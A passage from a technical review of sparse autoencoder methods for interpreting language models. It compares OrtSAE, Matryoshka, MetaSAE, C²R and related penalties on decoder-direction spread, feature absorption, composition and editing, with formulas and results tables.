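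Peng and colleagues also followed a case in which splitting occurred and then went away. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for inputs starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, its counterpart fired on only 24% of them, because a separate latent now fired for "ab". The new latent's direction was mostly the "ab" direction plus 0.36 of the general "a" direction, and new latents for "ap" and "as" had similar mixtures. This shared component brings the directions closer together, as Braun and colleagues assumed splitting would, but only modestly. If the underlying directions are perpendicular, the new latents have cosines of about 0.12 with one another and about a third with the general latent. In larger dictionaries, the general latent's firing rate on "ab" inputs recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active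 latents as the largest, so at least in this case, the splitting came from too low an L0.

### The right prediction by another route

A low prediction loss is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two dictionaries can preserve the network's predictions about equally well while having few latents in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B came close to the reference on loss recovered, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

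End-to-end training makes this problem worse because it optimises the prediction directly. The end-to-end dictionary in the table matched the local one on loss, but its activations were much further from the originals at every later layer. Part of this difference was harmless, because its reconstructions at layer 6 had only about 31% of the original length and GPT-2 rescales activations before using them. Correcting for length, as Braun and colleagues did, shrank the gap considerably but did not close it. With the downstream term, the errors in the later layers were almost the same as for local training.

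Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless from pernicious differences of this kind. They found that replaced activations, including ordinary autoencoder reconstructions, often fall outside the range the network produces by itself. A difference is harmless to a claim about behaviour if the later layers still compute the same result. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, because the output may then look right while someone studying the latents is describing a computation that the unaltered network never performs.

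Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to find out how readily optimisation exploits them. The pathways never fired on the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. They then used a search method that learns which direction in the activations to alter to change an answer, such as "he" to "she". On that pronoun task, with planted pathways that leave individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful changes worked mainly through the planted pathways. Measuring how far the altered activations lay from natural ones did not reveal this, because the changes that used planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations. On GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share from nearly all to under 5%. That penalty resembles the downstream term, so its success is a good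 reason to include one.

It is unclear how often this happens without planted pathways. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful changes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they prevented the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer in Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on unusual downstream activity. None of these tests involved a sparse autoencoder, so they show only that optimising for the output can find such routes.

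*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) tests the quality of end-to-end latents most directly. Karvonen trained dictionaries on KL divergence combined with a squared-error term at the autoencoder's own layer. These dictionaries had about the same prediction loss as ones trained on squared error alone and switched to the combined loss for the last 5% of the data, but they did notably worse on absorption, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. The absorption result casts particular doubt on the idea that end-to-end training splits features less, since absorption and splitting usually appear together.

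Karvonen offers two explanations. The first is that end-to-end training has to process text in order, so each batch contains related tokens, which may harm the latents. But the dictionaries he compared were all trained on the same text in the same order, so the lack of shuffling would have to hurt end-to-end training more than the alternatives. The second is that these latents may be more faithful to the network's computation and score worse on the benchmarks because that computation is tangled. This is hard to rule out, but the seed test is evidence against it for purely end-to-end dictionaries, because two training runs should find the same latents if those are the ones the network uses.

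## OrtSAE: training decoder directions to lie apart

End-to-end training widened the spread of decoder directions as a side effect of a different loss, so its results don't isolate the effect of spread. OrtSAE (orthogonal sparse autoencoder) is closer to a controlled experiment. Korznikov and colleagues added one term to the loss of a BatchTopK autoencoder to push close decoder directions apart. They kept the data and its order the same, so any difference between OrtSAE and plain BatchTopK dictionaries should come from that term.

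### How merging and absorption bring directions together

The argument for the penalty is that composition and absorption both produce decoder directions that lie too close together. A "red square" latent that combines the perpendicular directions $r$ and $s$ equally has the direction $(r+s)/\sqrt{2}$, whose cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. In an uneven mixture, the cosine with the stronger part is higher, so a latent that merges two perpendicular features always has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of them. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space almost never have a cosine as high as 0.2.

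This calculation assumes that the dictionary also has a latent for "red" or "square". If it has only combinations, "red square" and "red circle" share one of their two parts and have a cosine of 0.5, which still stands out. But if "red square" is the only latent that contains either part, it has no close neighbour. Two features that nearly always occur together could merge like this, and a penalty on close directions would not prevent it.

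For absorption, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, work through a model with two latents. Suppose the word "short" activates a general feature, "starts with S", with strength $z_1$, and a specific feature for the word itself with strength $z_2$, and that the two directions are perpendicular. Without absorption, each feature has its own latent. With absorption, the latent for "short" takes over a share $\alpha$ of the general feature, and the general latent supplies only the remaining $1-\alpha$. The reconstruction doesn't change, but the sum of the activations falls from $z_1 + z_2$ to

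$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 + \sqrt{\alpha^2 z_1^2 + z_2^2}$$

If both strengths are 1, complete absorption lowers the total from 2 to 1.41, and partial absorption lowers it by less. A TopK autoencoder, which counts active latents, gains only when absorption is complete and one latent does the work of two. In either case, the cosine between the two decoder directions rises from zero to

$$\frac{\alpha z_1}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 z_1^2 + z_2^2}}$$

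With equal strengths and complete absorption, the cosine is again 0.71, but it depends heavily on the relative strengths. If the specific feature is eight times as strong as the general one, complete absorption produces a cosine of only 0.12. The general latent then never fires on "short", yet the two directions are almost perpendicular, so a penalty on cosines has little effect on this kind of absorption.

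### The penalty, term by term

At each training step, Korznikov and colleagues shuffle the latents and divide them into $K$ equal chunks, $C_1, \dots, C_K$. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\ j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

The maximum selects each latent's closest neighbour within its chunk, so the penalty acts on near-duplicates and not on the small overlaps that every crowded dictionary has. Squaring gives close pairs much more weight, so a cosine of 0.71 contributes 0.5 and a cosine of 0.1 contributes 0.01. The two averages are over the latents in a chunk and then over the chunks. The complete loss is the usual reconstruction error, plus a small term that revives dead latents, plus 0.25 times this penalty.

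The penalty is nearest-neighbour similarity, the usual measure of spread, except that it squares the similarities and computes them within chunks. OrtSAE therefore trains directly on a measure that other researchers use to judge dictionaries.

Splitting the latents into chunks reduces computation. Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another takes about 2.1 billion cosines per step, and eight chunks of 8,192 need an eighth of that. Because the chunk size is fixed, doubling the dictionary doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it. Any two latents share a chunk only one time in eight, but over the roughly 244,000 steps of a training run, each pair is still compared about 30,000 times, which gives the penalty ample opportunity to separate them.

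Korznikov and colleagues reduced the computation further by applying the penalty only at every fifth step and making it five times as strong, which hardly changed the results. Training took 361 minutes with eight chunks and 340 with 64, compared with 325 for BatchTopK and 373 for a Matryoshka autoencoder.

The penalty does not depend on what the latents do, so it pushes apart two copies of one feature as hard as two distinct but related features. Later designs such as C²R instead weight their penalty by how active the latents are.

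### What changes when only the penalty changes

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens of web text and eight values of L0 from 25 to 130. Korznikov and colleagues repeated them at an L0 of 70 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. The table gives the layer-20 results. Lower scores are better for composition and absorption, and higher scores are better for explained variance and spurious correlation removal.

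| Model | Design | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Absorption rate | Spurious correlation removal | Composition rate | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.144 | 0.527 | 0.784 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.490 | 0.843 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 | 0.349 | 0.811 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 | 0.340 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.060 | 0.413 | 0.704 |
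| | BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.461 | 0.769 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.191 | 0.323 | 0.722 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.316 | 0.762 |

Comparing BatchTopK with OrtSAE isolates the effect of the penalty. Nearest-neighbour similarity fell by about two-thirds in both models, and on Gemma it came close to the 0.09 expected of random directions. Absorption fell by more than half. Spurious correlation removal improved clearly on Llama but only slightly on Gemma. Neither absorption nor spurious correlation removal measures how similar decoder directions are to each other, so these results are good evidence that pushing directions apart can improve a dictionary.

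Varying the number of chunks is a rough test of whether a stronger penalty has a larger effect. More chunks weaken the penalty, because a smaller chunk is less likely to contain a latent's true nearest neighbour. At layer 12, going from 4 chunks to 64 raised nearest-neighbour similarity from about 0.10 to 0.20 and absorption from about 0.15 to 0.20. The headline result for eight chunks at the same layer and L0 is a fall in absorption of 0.17, or 65%, which implies a rate of about 0.09. The two sets of absorption figures don't fit well together, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

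The improvement came with only slightly worse reconstruction. Explained variance fell by 0.007 in both models. At layer 12 with an L0 of 70, Gemma's prediction loss was 2.4533 without an autoencoder, 2.5312 with BatchTopK and 2.5319 with OrtSAE. Reconstruction should get somewhat worse when L0 is fixed, because a dictionary that uses two latents for "red square" has one fewer for everything else.

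The forum post that proposed penalising similar directions predicted that the penalty would do little harm if the network's features are nearly perpendicular and a lot of harm if they are not. The result is consistent with nearly perpendicular features but doesn't establish that the network has them, because with 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even autoencoders whose decoder directions barely move from their random starting values can match fully trained ReLU autoencoders on prediction loss.

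### Wider spread than Matryoshka, but more absorption

The Matryoshka autoencoder has no term for angles in its loss, yet it cut nearest-neighbour similarity on Gemma from 0.354 to 0.148. OrtSAE cut it further, to 0.112, but had six times as much absorption as Matryoshka on Gemma and three times as much on Llama. It also did worse than Matryoshka on spurious correlation removal in both models. Ranking the four designs by spread would put OrtSAE first, even though Matryoshka did better on both of these tests of how the latents behave. OrtSAE reconstructed better, explaining 2.5 percentage points more of the variance than Matryoshka on Gemma and 4 points more on Llama.

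Jin and colleagues trained the same designs independently and found the same reversal. For Gemma, they used an L0 of 100 and 65,536 latents and averaged the figures over five random seeds. They also added Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

| Model and layer | Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Nearest-neighbour similarity | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 |
| | Absorption rate | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 |
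| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | Nearest-neighbour similarity | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| | Absorption rate | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | Nearest-neighbour similarity | 0.268 | 0.142 | 0.095 |
| | Absorption rate | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

On Gemma, Matryoshka had less absorption than OrtSAE, with non-overlapping 95% intervals of 0.029 to 0.043 and 0.062 to 0.102. It also had less at another layer, with twice as much training data and with a different collection of text. The two designs had about the same absorption only on Qwen, where there was almost none to remove.

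The reversal makes sense given how each design works. If a Matryoshka autoencoder has the general latent, "starts with S", in its inner dictionary and the latent for "short" outside it, the general latent has to fire on "short" or the inner reconstruction gets worse. This acts on absorption directly, and the decoder directions spread out as a result, because absorbing latents no longer include a copy of the general direction. OrtSAE instead discourages the copying. Jin and colleagues object that this addresses absorption only indirectly, because absorption happens when the general latent fails to fire, and the encoder determines when a latent fires.

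Absorption can survive the penalty. By the cosine formula, a latent that completely absorbs a general feature one-eighth as strong as its own feature has a cosine of 0.12 with the general latent, about the same as the average nearest-neighbour similarity in OrtSAE's Gemma dictionary. High similarity, as in the ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries, is therefore a useful warning of absorption, but once similarity is close to the random level, a further fall is a poor guide to how much absorption remains.

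Jin and colleagues also ran two tests of removing latents, again on Gemma. For spurious correlation removal, BatchTopK scored 0.035, OrtSAE 0.086 and Matryoshka 0.117. The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents tied to one class and checks whether classifiers for the other classes still work. BatchTopK scored 0.0045, OrtSAE 0.0061 and Matryoshka 0.0370. Spread would be a poor guide to performance on this test, because OrtSAE has a much wider spread than Matryoshka but only about a sixth of its score.

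### Why interpretability scores barely move

Automated interpretability scores hardly differed between OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Korznikov and colleagues scored 1,000 latents per dictionary and found the three designs comparable at every L0 they tested. In the five-seed comparison by Jin and colleagues, OrtSAE averaged 0.930 and the other two each averaged 0.931, with intervals of about ±0.01. Sparse probing and RAVEL showed no clear differences between the designs either.

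One of Korznikov and colleagues' examples suggests why the interpretability score doesn't reflect the improvement. They approximated BatchTopK latents as sums of OrtSAE latents, keeping cases in which the sum had a cosine above 0.95 with the original and every part had a weight of at least 0.1. A BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" was the sum of an OrtSAE latent that also fires only on "Queen" and another for royal titles in general. The BatchTopK latent's decoder direction therefore includes the general idea of royalty, which OrtSAE leaves to a separate latent. But both "Queen" latents fire on the same word, so a language model can describe them equally well, and a score based only on when latents fire can't reflect the difference.

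Other latents split in the same way. A latent for "jaw" became separate latents for the word, mouths in general and the letters "aw". A latent for "module" became separate latents for the word, parts and segments, and complex systems. These decompositions look like absorption in reverse, but they are a few selected examples and don't show how often a BatchTopK latent splits this cleanly.

In a second experiment, a uniform penalty also left interpretability scores unchanged but helped with editing. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, took a trained TopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B and trained it further on mathematics problems. At each step, they penalised the squared cosines between all pairs in a random sample of 1,024 latents. They then fixed the decoder, inserted the autoencoder into the language model and adjusted the model's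 weights to work with it. Accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not fall.

To test editing, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems, giving 3,960 cases. A good edit changes the name but not the reasoning. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, at similar mathematical accuracy. The effect on the rest of the answer was less consistent. The share of the original wording kept in order rose from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strongest, but fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones.

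Miller and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much editing one latent can affect others. The limit grows with the total squared overlap between that latent and the rest of the dictionary. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this total must average at least 27, by the same argument that gives the Welch bound. No penalty can bring that average near zero, so the name-swapping results are stronger evidence than the theory. But those results come from a language model that had been adapted to the dictionary through training. OrtSAE showed no advantage on RAVEL, which tests edits in an unaltered model.

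### Are the new directions meaningful?

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that OrtSAE discovers "9% more distinct features". This is easy to misread, because the 9% is a share of one dictionary's latents, not an increase over another dictionary. They compared one OrtSAE and one BatchTopK dictionary, both with an L0 of 70, and called a latent unique if its cosine with every latent in the other dictionary was at most 0.2. By this rule, 9% of the OrtSAE latents (about 5,900) were unique, compared with 1.5% of the BatchTopK latents (about 980). The study did not count features that the network is known to have.

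The asymmetry fits the argument for spread. If BatchTopK latents bunch together, many of them can match the same OrtSAE latent, so few are left without a counterpart. An OrtSAE dictionary of the same size has fewer latents in each bunch and more that point in other directions. But the lack of a counterpart doesn't show that a latent corresponds to anything in the network, because random directions would lack counterparts too.

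Dead latents could account for some of the difference. A latent that never fires doesn't affect the reconstruction, but the penalty still moves its decoder direction away from its neighbours. Jin and colleagues found that 4.61% of latents were dead in their OrtSAE dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK and 0.10% for Matryoshka. If Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary had the same share of dead latents, and their count of unique latents included them, up to half of the unique latents could be dead. This is only a possibility to check, because the two groups trained their dictionaries separately.

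The interpretability results can't settle the question because they average over the whole dictionary. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, around 90 would be unique. If those scored 0.2 lower than the rest, the average would fall by only 0.018, which is easy to miss. The reconstruction results don't settle it either. Explained variance fell slightly, but splitting up combined features could have lowered it enough to hide a gain from new ones.

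Evidence from other dictionaries suggests that some of OrtSAE's unique latents are meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that latents without a counterpart in a second training run were often quite interpretable, and concluded that any single run probably misses some interpretable features. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that rarely reappear across seeds matter less to the reconstruction and the network's predictions. OrtSAE's unique latents could resemble either group.

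A researcher could score the live unique latents separately for interpretability and check whether they return when OrtSAE is trained from another seed. The stitching method of Leask and colleagues could then test whether these latents add information to the BatchTopK dictionary. Counting the unique latents between two BatchTopK dictionaries trained from different seeds would show how many appear without the orthogonality penalty.

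### Composition scores that partly measure spread again

Korznikov and colleagues use four measures to judge whether OrtSAE's latents stand for single concepts. Three of them depend only on decoder directions: the share of unique latents, the clustering coefficient and the composition rate. To compute the clustering coefficient, they link every pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, then measure how often two latents linked to a third are also linked to each other. Only the fourth measure, absorption, involves the network's activations, so the four results are less independent than they appear.

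The composition rate depends on how well a meta-SAE, with a quarter as many latents as the dictionary, can rebuild each decoder direction from about four parts. It can do this well only if many directions share parts it can learn, such as "red" and "square". The penalty discourages directions from sharing parts, whatever those parts mean, so training with it should lower the composition rate even if the latents become no more meaningful.

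A meta-SAE could copy a quarter of a set of random directions exactly and approximate each of the others with its four closest latents, which would explain only about 2% of the variance in those others. Overall, it would explain about 27% of the variance, less than for any trained dictionary in the layer-20 results, so this measure could rate random directions as the least composite even though they have no relation to the network.

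The circularity is only partial, because directions can share parts without being close. If every latent were an equal mixture of four nearly perpendicular parts from a shared set, and no two latents shared more than one part, the highest cosines would be about 0.25. That would count as good spread among the designs in the table, but a meta-SAE that had learned those parts could rebuild every direction almost perfectly. A low composition rate therefore rules out some kinds of sharing that nearest-neighbour similarity would not detect.

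The same score is better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because their loss doesn't train on cosines or directly reward a low score. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the largest Matryoshka dictionary's directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. The BatchTopK figure rose with dictionary size, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly constant. But a composition rate can't replace the other tests, because OrtSAE and Matryoshka have almost the same rate on Gemma at layer 20 (0.340 and 0.349) despite the sixfold difference in absorption.

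Some later work treats composition and spread as the same thing. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange latents in a tree, where a specific latent can fire only when its more general parent does. They measure composition as the average maximum cosine between latent directions, which is nearest-neighbour similarity. Jin and colleagues do the same, reporting the similarities in their results table as composition. For OrtSAE, a low score on this measure shows only that its penalty on cosines reduced them. Tree SAE has no such penalty, so its low score, close to Matryoshka's, is a real finding about its spread, but it adds no separate evidence that fewer concepts have merged.

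## Penalties that separate only some directions

OrtSAE penalises close decoder directions whatever the cause. Among later methods, MetaSAEs penalise directions that share parts with many others, C²R gives more weight to close latents that are also active, and Miller and colleagues penalise every overlap in the dictionary, however small. Comparing their results helps to show whether closeness is harmful in itself or only a sign of another problem.

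### Directions built from shared parts

Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to diagnose composition after training had finished. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, made it part of the training. Each decoder direction $d_i$ receives a penalty that depends on how well the meta-SAE can rebuild it:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction, and the main autoencoder's loss includes $\lambda$ times the average of $p_i$. A direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds exactly has a penalty of 1. If the meta-SAE captures none of a unit-length direction, the penalty is 0.37 when $\sigma^2 = 1$. Training alternates between ten steps on the main autoencoder, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five on the meta-SAE. Each direction moves away from its current reconstruction, and the meta-SAE then adapts to the new directions.

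The meta-SAE penalty can act on latents that OrtSAE's penalty hardly affects. If latents each mix four parts from a shared set, a meta-SAE can rebuild them even when their cosines stay below 0.25, which limits OrtSAE's penalty for each to at most 0.06. OrtSAE would penalise an isolated pair of near-duplicates almost as strongly as it can, but Levinson's meta-SAE may never learn a latent for a single pair, because it had only 1,800 latents for 20,480 directions, or about one for every eleven.

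Levinson trained BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 64 on GPT-2 large and measured how often latents fire together, using the phi coefficient. This is the correlation between two latents' on-off firing patterns, and its absolute value is averaged over all pairs. Each cell below gives the change in this average, then the change in squared reconstruction error, both relative to an autoencoder without the penalty.

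| Strength $\lambda$ | $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9%, +2.0% | −3.8%, +3.5% | −3.5%, +1.8% |
| 0.3 | −1.5%, +5.5% | −7.5%, +9.3% | −4.4%, +5.7% |
| 1.0 | +3.8%, +13.1% | +2.8%, +19.6% | +2.6%, +13.5% |

At a strength of 1.0, latents fired together more than they did without the penalty, and reconstruction was much worse. Co-firing also rose at this strength on Gemma 2 9B. Levinson describes the effect as growing steadily with strength, which these figures contradict. Levinson's explanation for the failure is that too strong a penalty separates directions even when what they share reflects real structure in the data.

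The best result, a 7.5% fall, may be largely due to the choice of baseline. The baseline autoencoder had an average of 0.00227, but four other autoencoders trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215 and differed from one another by about 0.00001. The penalised dictionary's 0.00210 is just 2% below the average of those four, and the other eight settings all gave higher averages than the four did. Unless Levinson measured the baseline and the other four differently, there is little evidence that the penalty reduces co-firing.

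Less co-firing isn't always an improvement either, because absorption also lowers it. Suppose a general latent fires on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and a specific latent fires on 10 of those 100. Their phi coefficient is 0.30. If the specific latent absorbs the general one, the two never fire together and the coefficient falls to −0.03, so the dictionary scores better even though it is worse. Levinson doesn't report absorption or the cosines between decoder directions, so the effect on spread is unknown.

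The interpretability results are somewhat better. Levinson used a fuzzing score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones. With the penalty, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the unpenalised dictionary. Training with a meta-SAE but no penalty made no consistent difference, so the gain probably comes from the penalty. The penalised autoencoder raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% without the penalty. On Gemma, the same setting ($\lambda = 0.3$, $\sigma^2 = 1$) improved the fuzzing score by 8.6%, but those autoencoders had not finished training.

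Levinson's examples show how hard it is to tell a useful separation from feature splitting. A latent for the word "too" (score 0.727) became one for the meaning "excess" (0.681) and one for the meaning "also" (0.174). A latent for "let" (0.641) became three, one each for suggestions, changes of topic and permission, with an average score of 0.47. The two meanings of "too" are plausibly separate features in GPT-2, but the three uses of "let" look more like one feature divided among narrower latents.

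### Close latents that are also active

C²R is based on how latents divide activity across a batch of inputs. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one latent fires on all of them, its activations have a norm (the square root of their summed squares) of 10. If two latents with the same direction fire on 50 inputs each, their norms are 7.07 each, for a total of 14.1. Ordinary sparsity terms are equal in both cases, because the activations sum to 100 and one latent fires per input. A penalty on the norms favours the single latent.

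Applied to every pair, such a penalty would also merge unrelated features. Jin and colleagues therefore apply it only to each latent and its nearest neighbour, and weight it by their similarity:

$$L_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_{j(i)}\|\big)$$

$Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations across the batch, $j(i)$ is its nearest neighbour, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between their decoder directions, or zero if that is negative. Training can lower this penalty by concentrating the activity in one of the two latents or by moving their directions apart. The push on the directions resembles OrtSAE's, but it is stronger when the latents are more active. A pair that never fires gets no push, which may be why 0.90% of C²R's latents were dead, compared with 4.61% of OrtSAE's.

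The paper's abstract says C²R penalises similar latents for firing together, but the formula doesn't measure whether they do. Its norms are the same whether two latents fire on the same 50 inputs or on different ones. This helps the method, because the latents produced by splitting or complete absorption tend to fire on different inputs.

The norms alone wouldn't remove absorption entirely. Suppose the general feature "starts with S" has strength 1 on 100 inputs, and ten of these contain "short", which has its own feature of strength 1. Complete absorption reduces the sum of activations from 110 to 104, so ordinary training favours it, but raises the sum of norms from 13.2 to 14.0. Slight absorption lowers both. The sum of norms is smallest when the latent for "short" takes over a quarter of the general feature. In general, the norms oppose further absorption only when the share taken over,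 $\alpha$, satisfies

$$\alpha \geq \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

where $A$ is the summed squared strength of the general feature on inputs without the specific one, and $B$ is that of the specific feature. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met this condition. Below the threshold, only the cosine factor discourages absorption, since it falls to zero when the directions are perpendicular. Separating directions is therefore an essential part of C²R's method.

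In the five-seed comparison on Gemma-2-2B, C²R and OrtSAE had almost the same nearest-neighbour similarity (0.099 and 0.104). Absorption was 0.066 for C²R and 0.082 for OrtSAE, with overlapping intervals. C²R also had less absorption than OrtSAE on Llama-3-8B (0.041 against 0.098), at another layer of Gemma, and with other training data. Matryoshka autoencoders had even less absorption in every comparison except on Qwen3-8B. C²R and OrtSAE had about the same interpretability scores and reconstruction.

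C²R and OrtSAE differed most on targeted probe perturbation, where they scored 0.0226 and 0.0061. On spurious correlation removal, they scored 0.105 and 0.086. Their decoder directions were almost equally spread out, so spread can't explain these differences. C²R's use of activations is the more likely cause.

### More spread, and less absorption without it

Jin and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty and tested two versions with a component removed, one that applies the penalty to all pairs instead of only nearest neighbours and one that drops the weighting by cosine. The output score compares the language model's predictions with and without the autoencoder. It is 1 if the predictions are identical and 0 if the reconstruction harms them as much as setting the whole layer to zero.

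| Version of C²R | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Absorption rate | Interpretability | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.332 | 0.199 | 0.920 | 0.960 |
| Strength 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.193 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| Strength 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| Strength 1 | 0.168 | 0.135 | 0.941 | 0.963 |
| Strength 5 | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Strength 10 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.917 | 0.952 |
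| All pairs | 0.566 | 0.026 | 0.949 | 0.944 |
| No cosine weighting | 0.433 | 0.052 | 0.987 | 0.844 |

Each increase in the penalty's strength widened the spread and reduced absorption, but interpretability peaked at a strength of 0.5. The decline above 0.5 is larger than the variation between seeds in the other experiment, so it may be real, although Jin and colleagues give no intervals for these runs. Raising the strength from 5 to 10 increased the remaining distortion of the model's predictions by 29%. The best strength depends on whether a researcher cares more about absorption, interpretability or reconstruction.

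Both altered versions had less absorption than the standard version, even though their decoder directions were more tightly clustered than with no penalty, so wide spread is not necessary for low absorption. But neither version is a good dictionary. Without the cosine weighting, the autoencoder distorted the model's predictions almost four times as much as with no penalty, while interpretability reached 0.987. Low absorption and high interpretability could both occur if, for example, the penalty suppressed many specific latents. Few would then remain to absorb the general ones, and those still active might be easy to describe.

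Autoencoders with similar spread can also have very different rates of absorption. At a strength of 1, C²R had slightly wider spread than the Matryoshka autoencoder from the five-seed comparison (0.168 against 0.187) but nearly four times its absorption. Adding C²R to OrtSAE cut nearest-neighbour similarity from 0.105 to 0.066, below the 0.090 expected of random directions, but absorption fell only from 0.061 to 0.052, a change smaller than the uncertainty in the five-seed results. Adding C²R to a TopK autoencoder, which began with much more clustering, cut absorption from 0.268 to 0.075 and raised interpretability from 0.876 to 0.923. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the unusually close pairs that ordinary training produces.

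### Penalising every overlap

Miller and colleagues penalise all pairs equally, without considering activity or shared parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\|x\|} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \cos^2(d_i, d_j)$$

Squaring the cosine similarities discards their sign, so opposite directions count as much as duplicates. In a full dictionary, most of the sum of these squares is overlap that no arrangement of directions can remove. This overlap averages at least 27 per latent, and an exact duplicate adds only 1. A small fall in the sum can therefore reflect a large reduction in clustering.

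Miller and colleagues compared no penalty with strengths of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Overlap fell at each step, and the success rate for swapping one man's name for another rose. Results were less consistent for the broader aim of editing one concept without disturbing others. To measure disturbance inside the autoencoder, they compared which latents fired while the model wrote its answers with and without the edit. The divergence was 0.222 without a penalty, rose to 0.254 and 0.235 with the two weaker penalties, and fell to 0.214 with the strongest.

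Results for other concepts were also mixed. When the researchers swapped animals, the new animal appeared in 91% of answers without a penalty and 93% with the strongest one, and correct solutions to the mathematics problems rose from 63% to 73%. When they swapped locations, the new word appeared in 60% of answers without the penalty and 56% with it.

These figures come from edits that set the inserted latent's activation to 200, and the penalty's effect depends on that value. The strongest penalty lowered the success rate for animals from 65% to 49% at an activation of 10, but raised it from 80% to 91% at 300. The penalty may make strong edits more reliable without making a latent more effective at ordinary strengths.

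The experiment also can't isolate the effect of how widely the decoder directions are spread. The encoder adapted to the penalised decoder along with the language model, and the dictionary with the strongest penalty used about a third fewer latents than the one without a penalty. Using fewer latents could change how edits spread even if the angles stayed the same. On Llama 3.2 1B, name swaps again improved as the penalty grew. Interpretability on the Gemma dictionaries did not change significantly. The evaluator matched descriptions to the right passage 37% to 47% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

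### Which kind of closeness is the fault?

The case for separating every pair comes from the theory of sparse coding. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a dictionary needs low maximum overlap, or a similar property, before noisy observations can determine a unique sparse code. Miller and colleagues restate a classic version of this result for activations without noise. If the largest absolute cosine in a dictionary is $\mu$, no activation has two different decompositions into $K$ or fewer latents, provided that

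$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

This guarantee is too weak to justify the penalties at the sizes researchers use. For a Gemma dictionary of 65,536 latents, it covers at most 24 active latents, even if the closest pair's cosine is at the Welch bound of 0.0205. If that cosine is 0.1, the guarantee covers at most five. The C²R and OrtSAE dictionaries in the five-seed comparison had an L0 of 100. The theorem describes the worst case, so codes may often be unique well beyond its limit, but it doesn't show that spreading out a realistic dictionary's directions makes its features identifiable.

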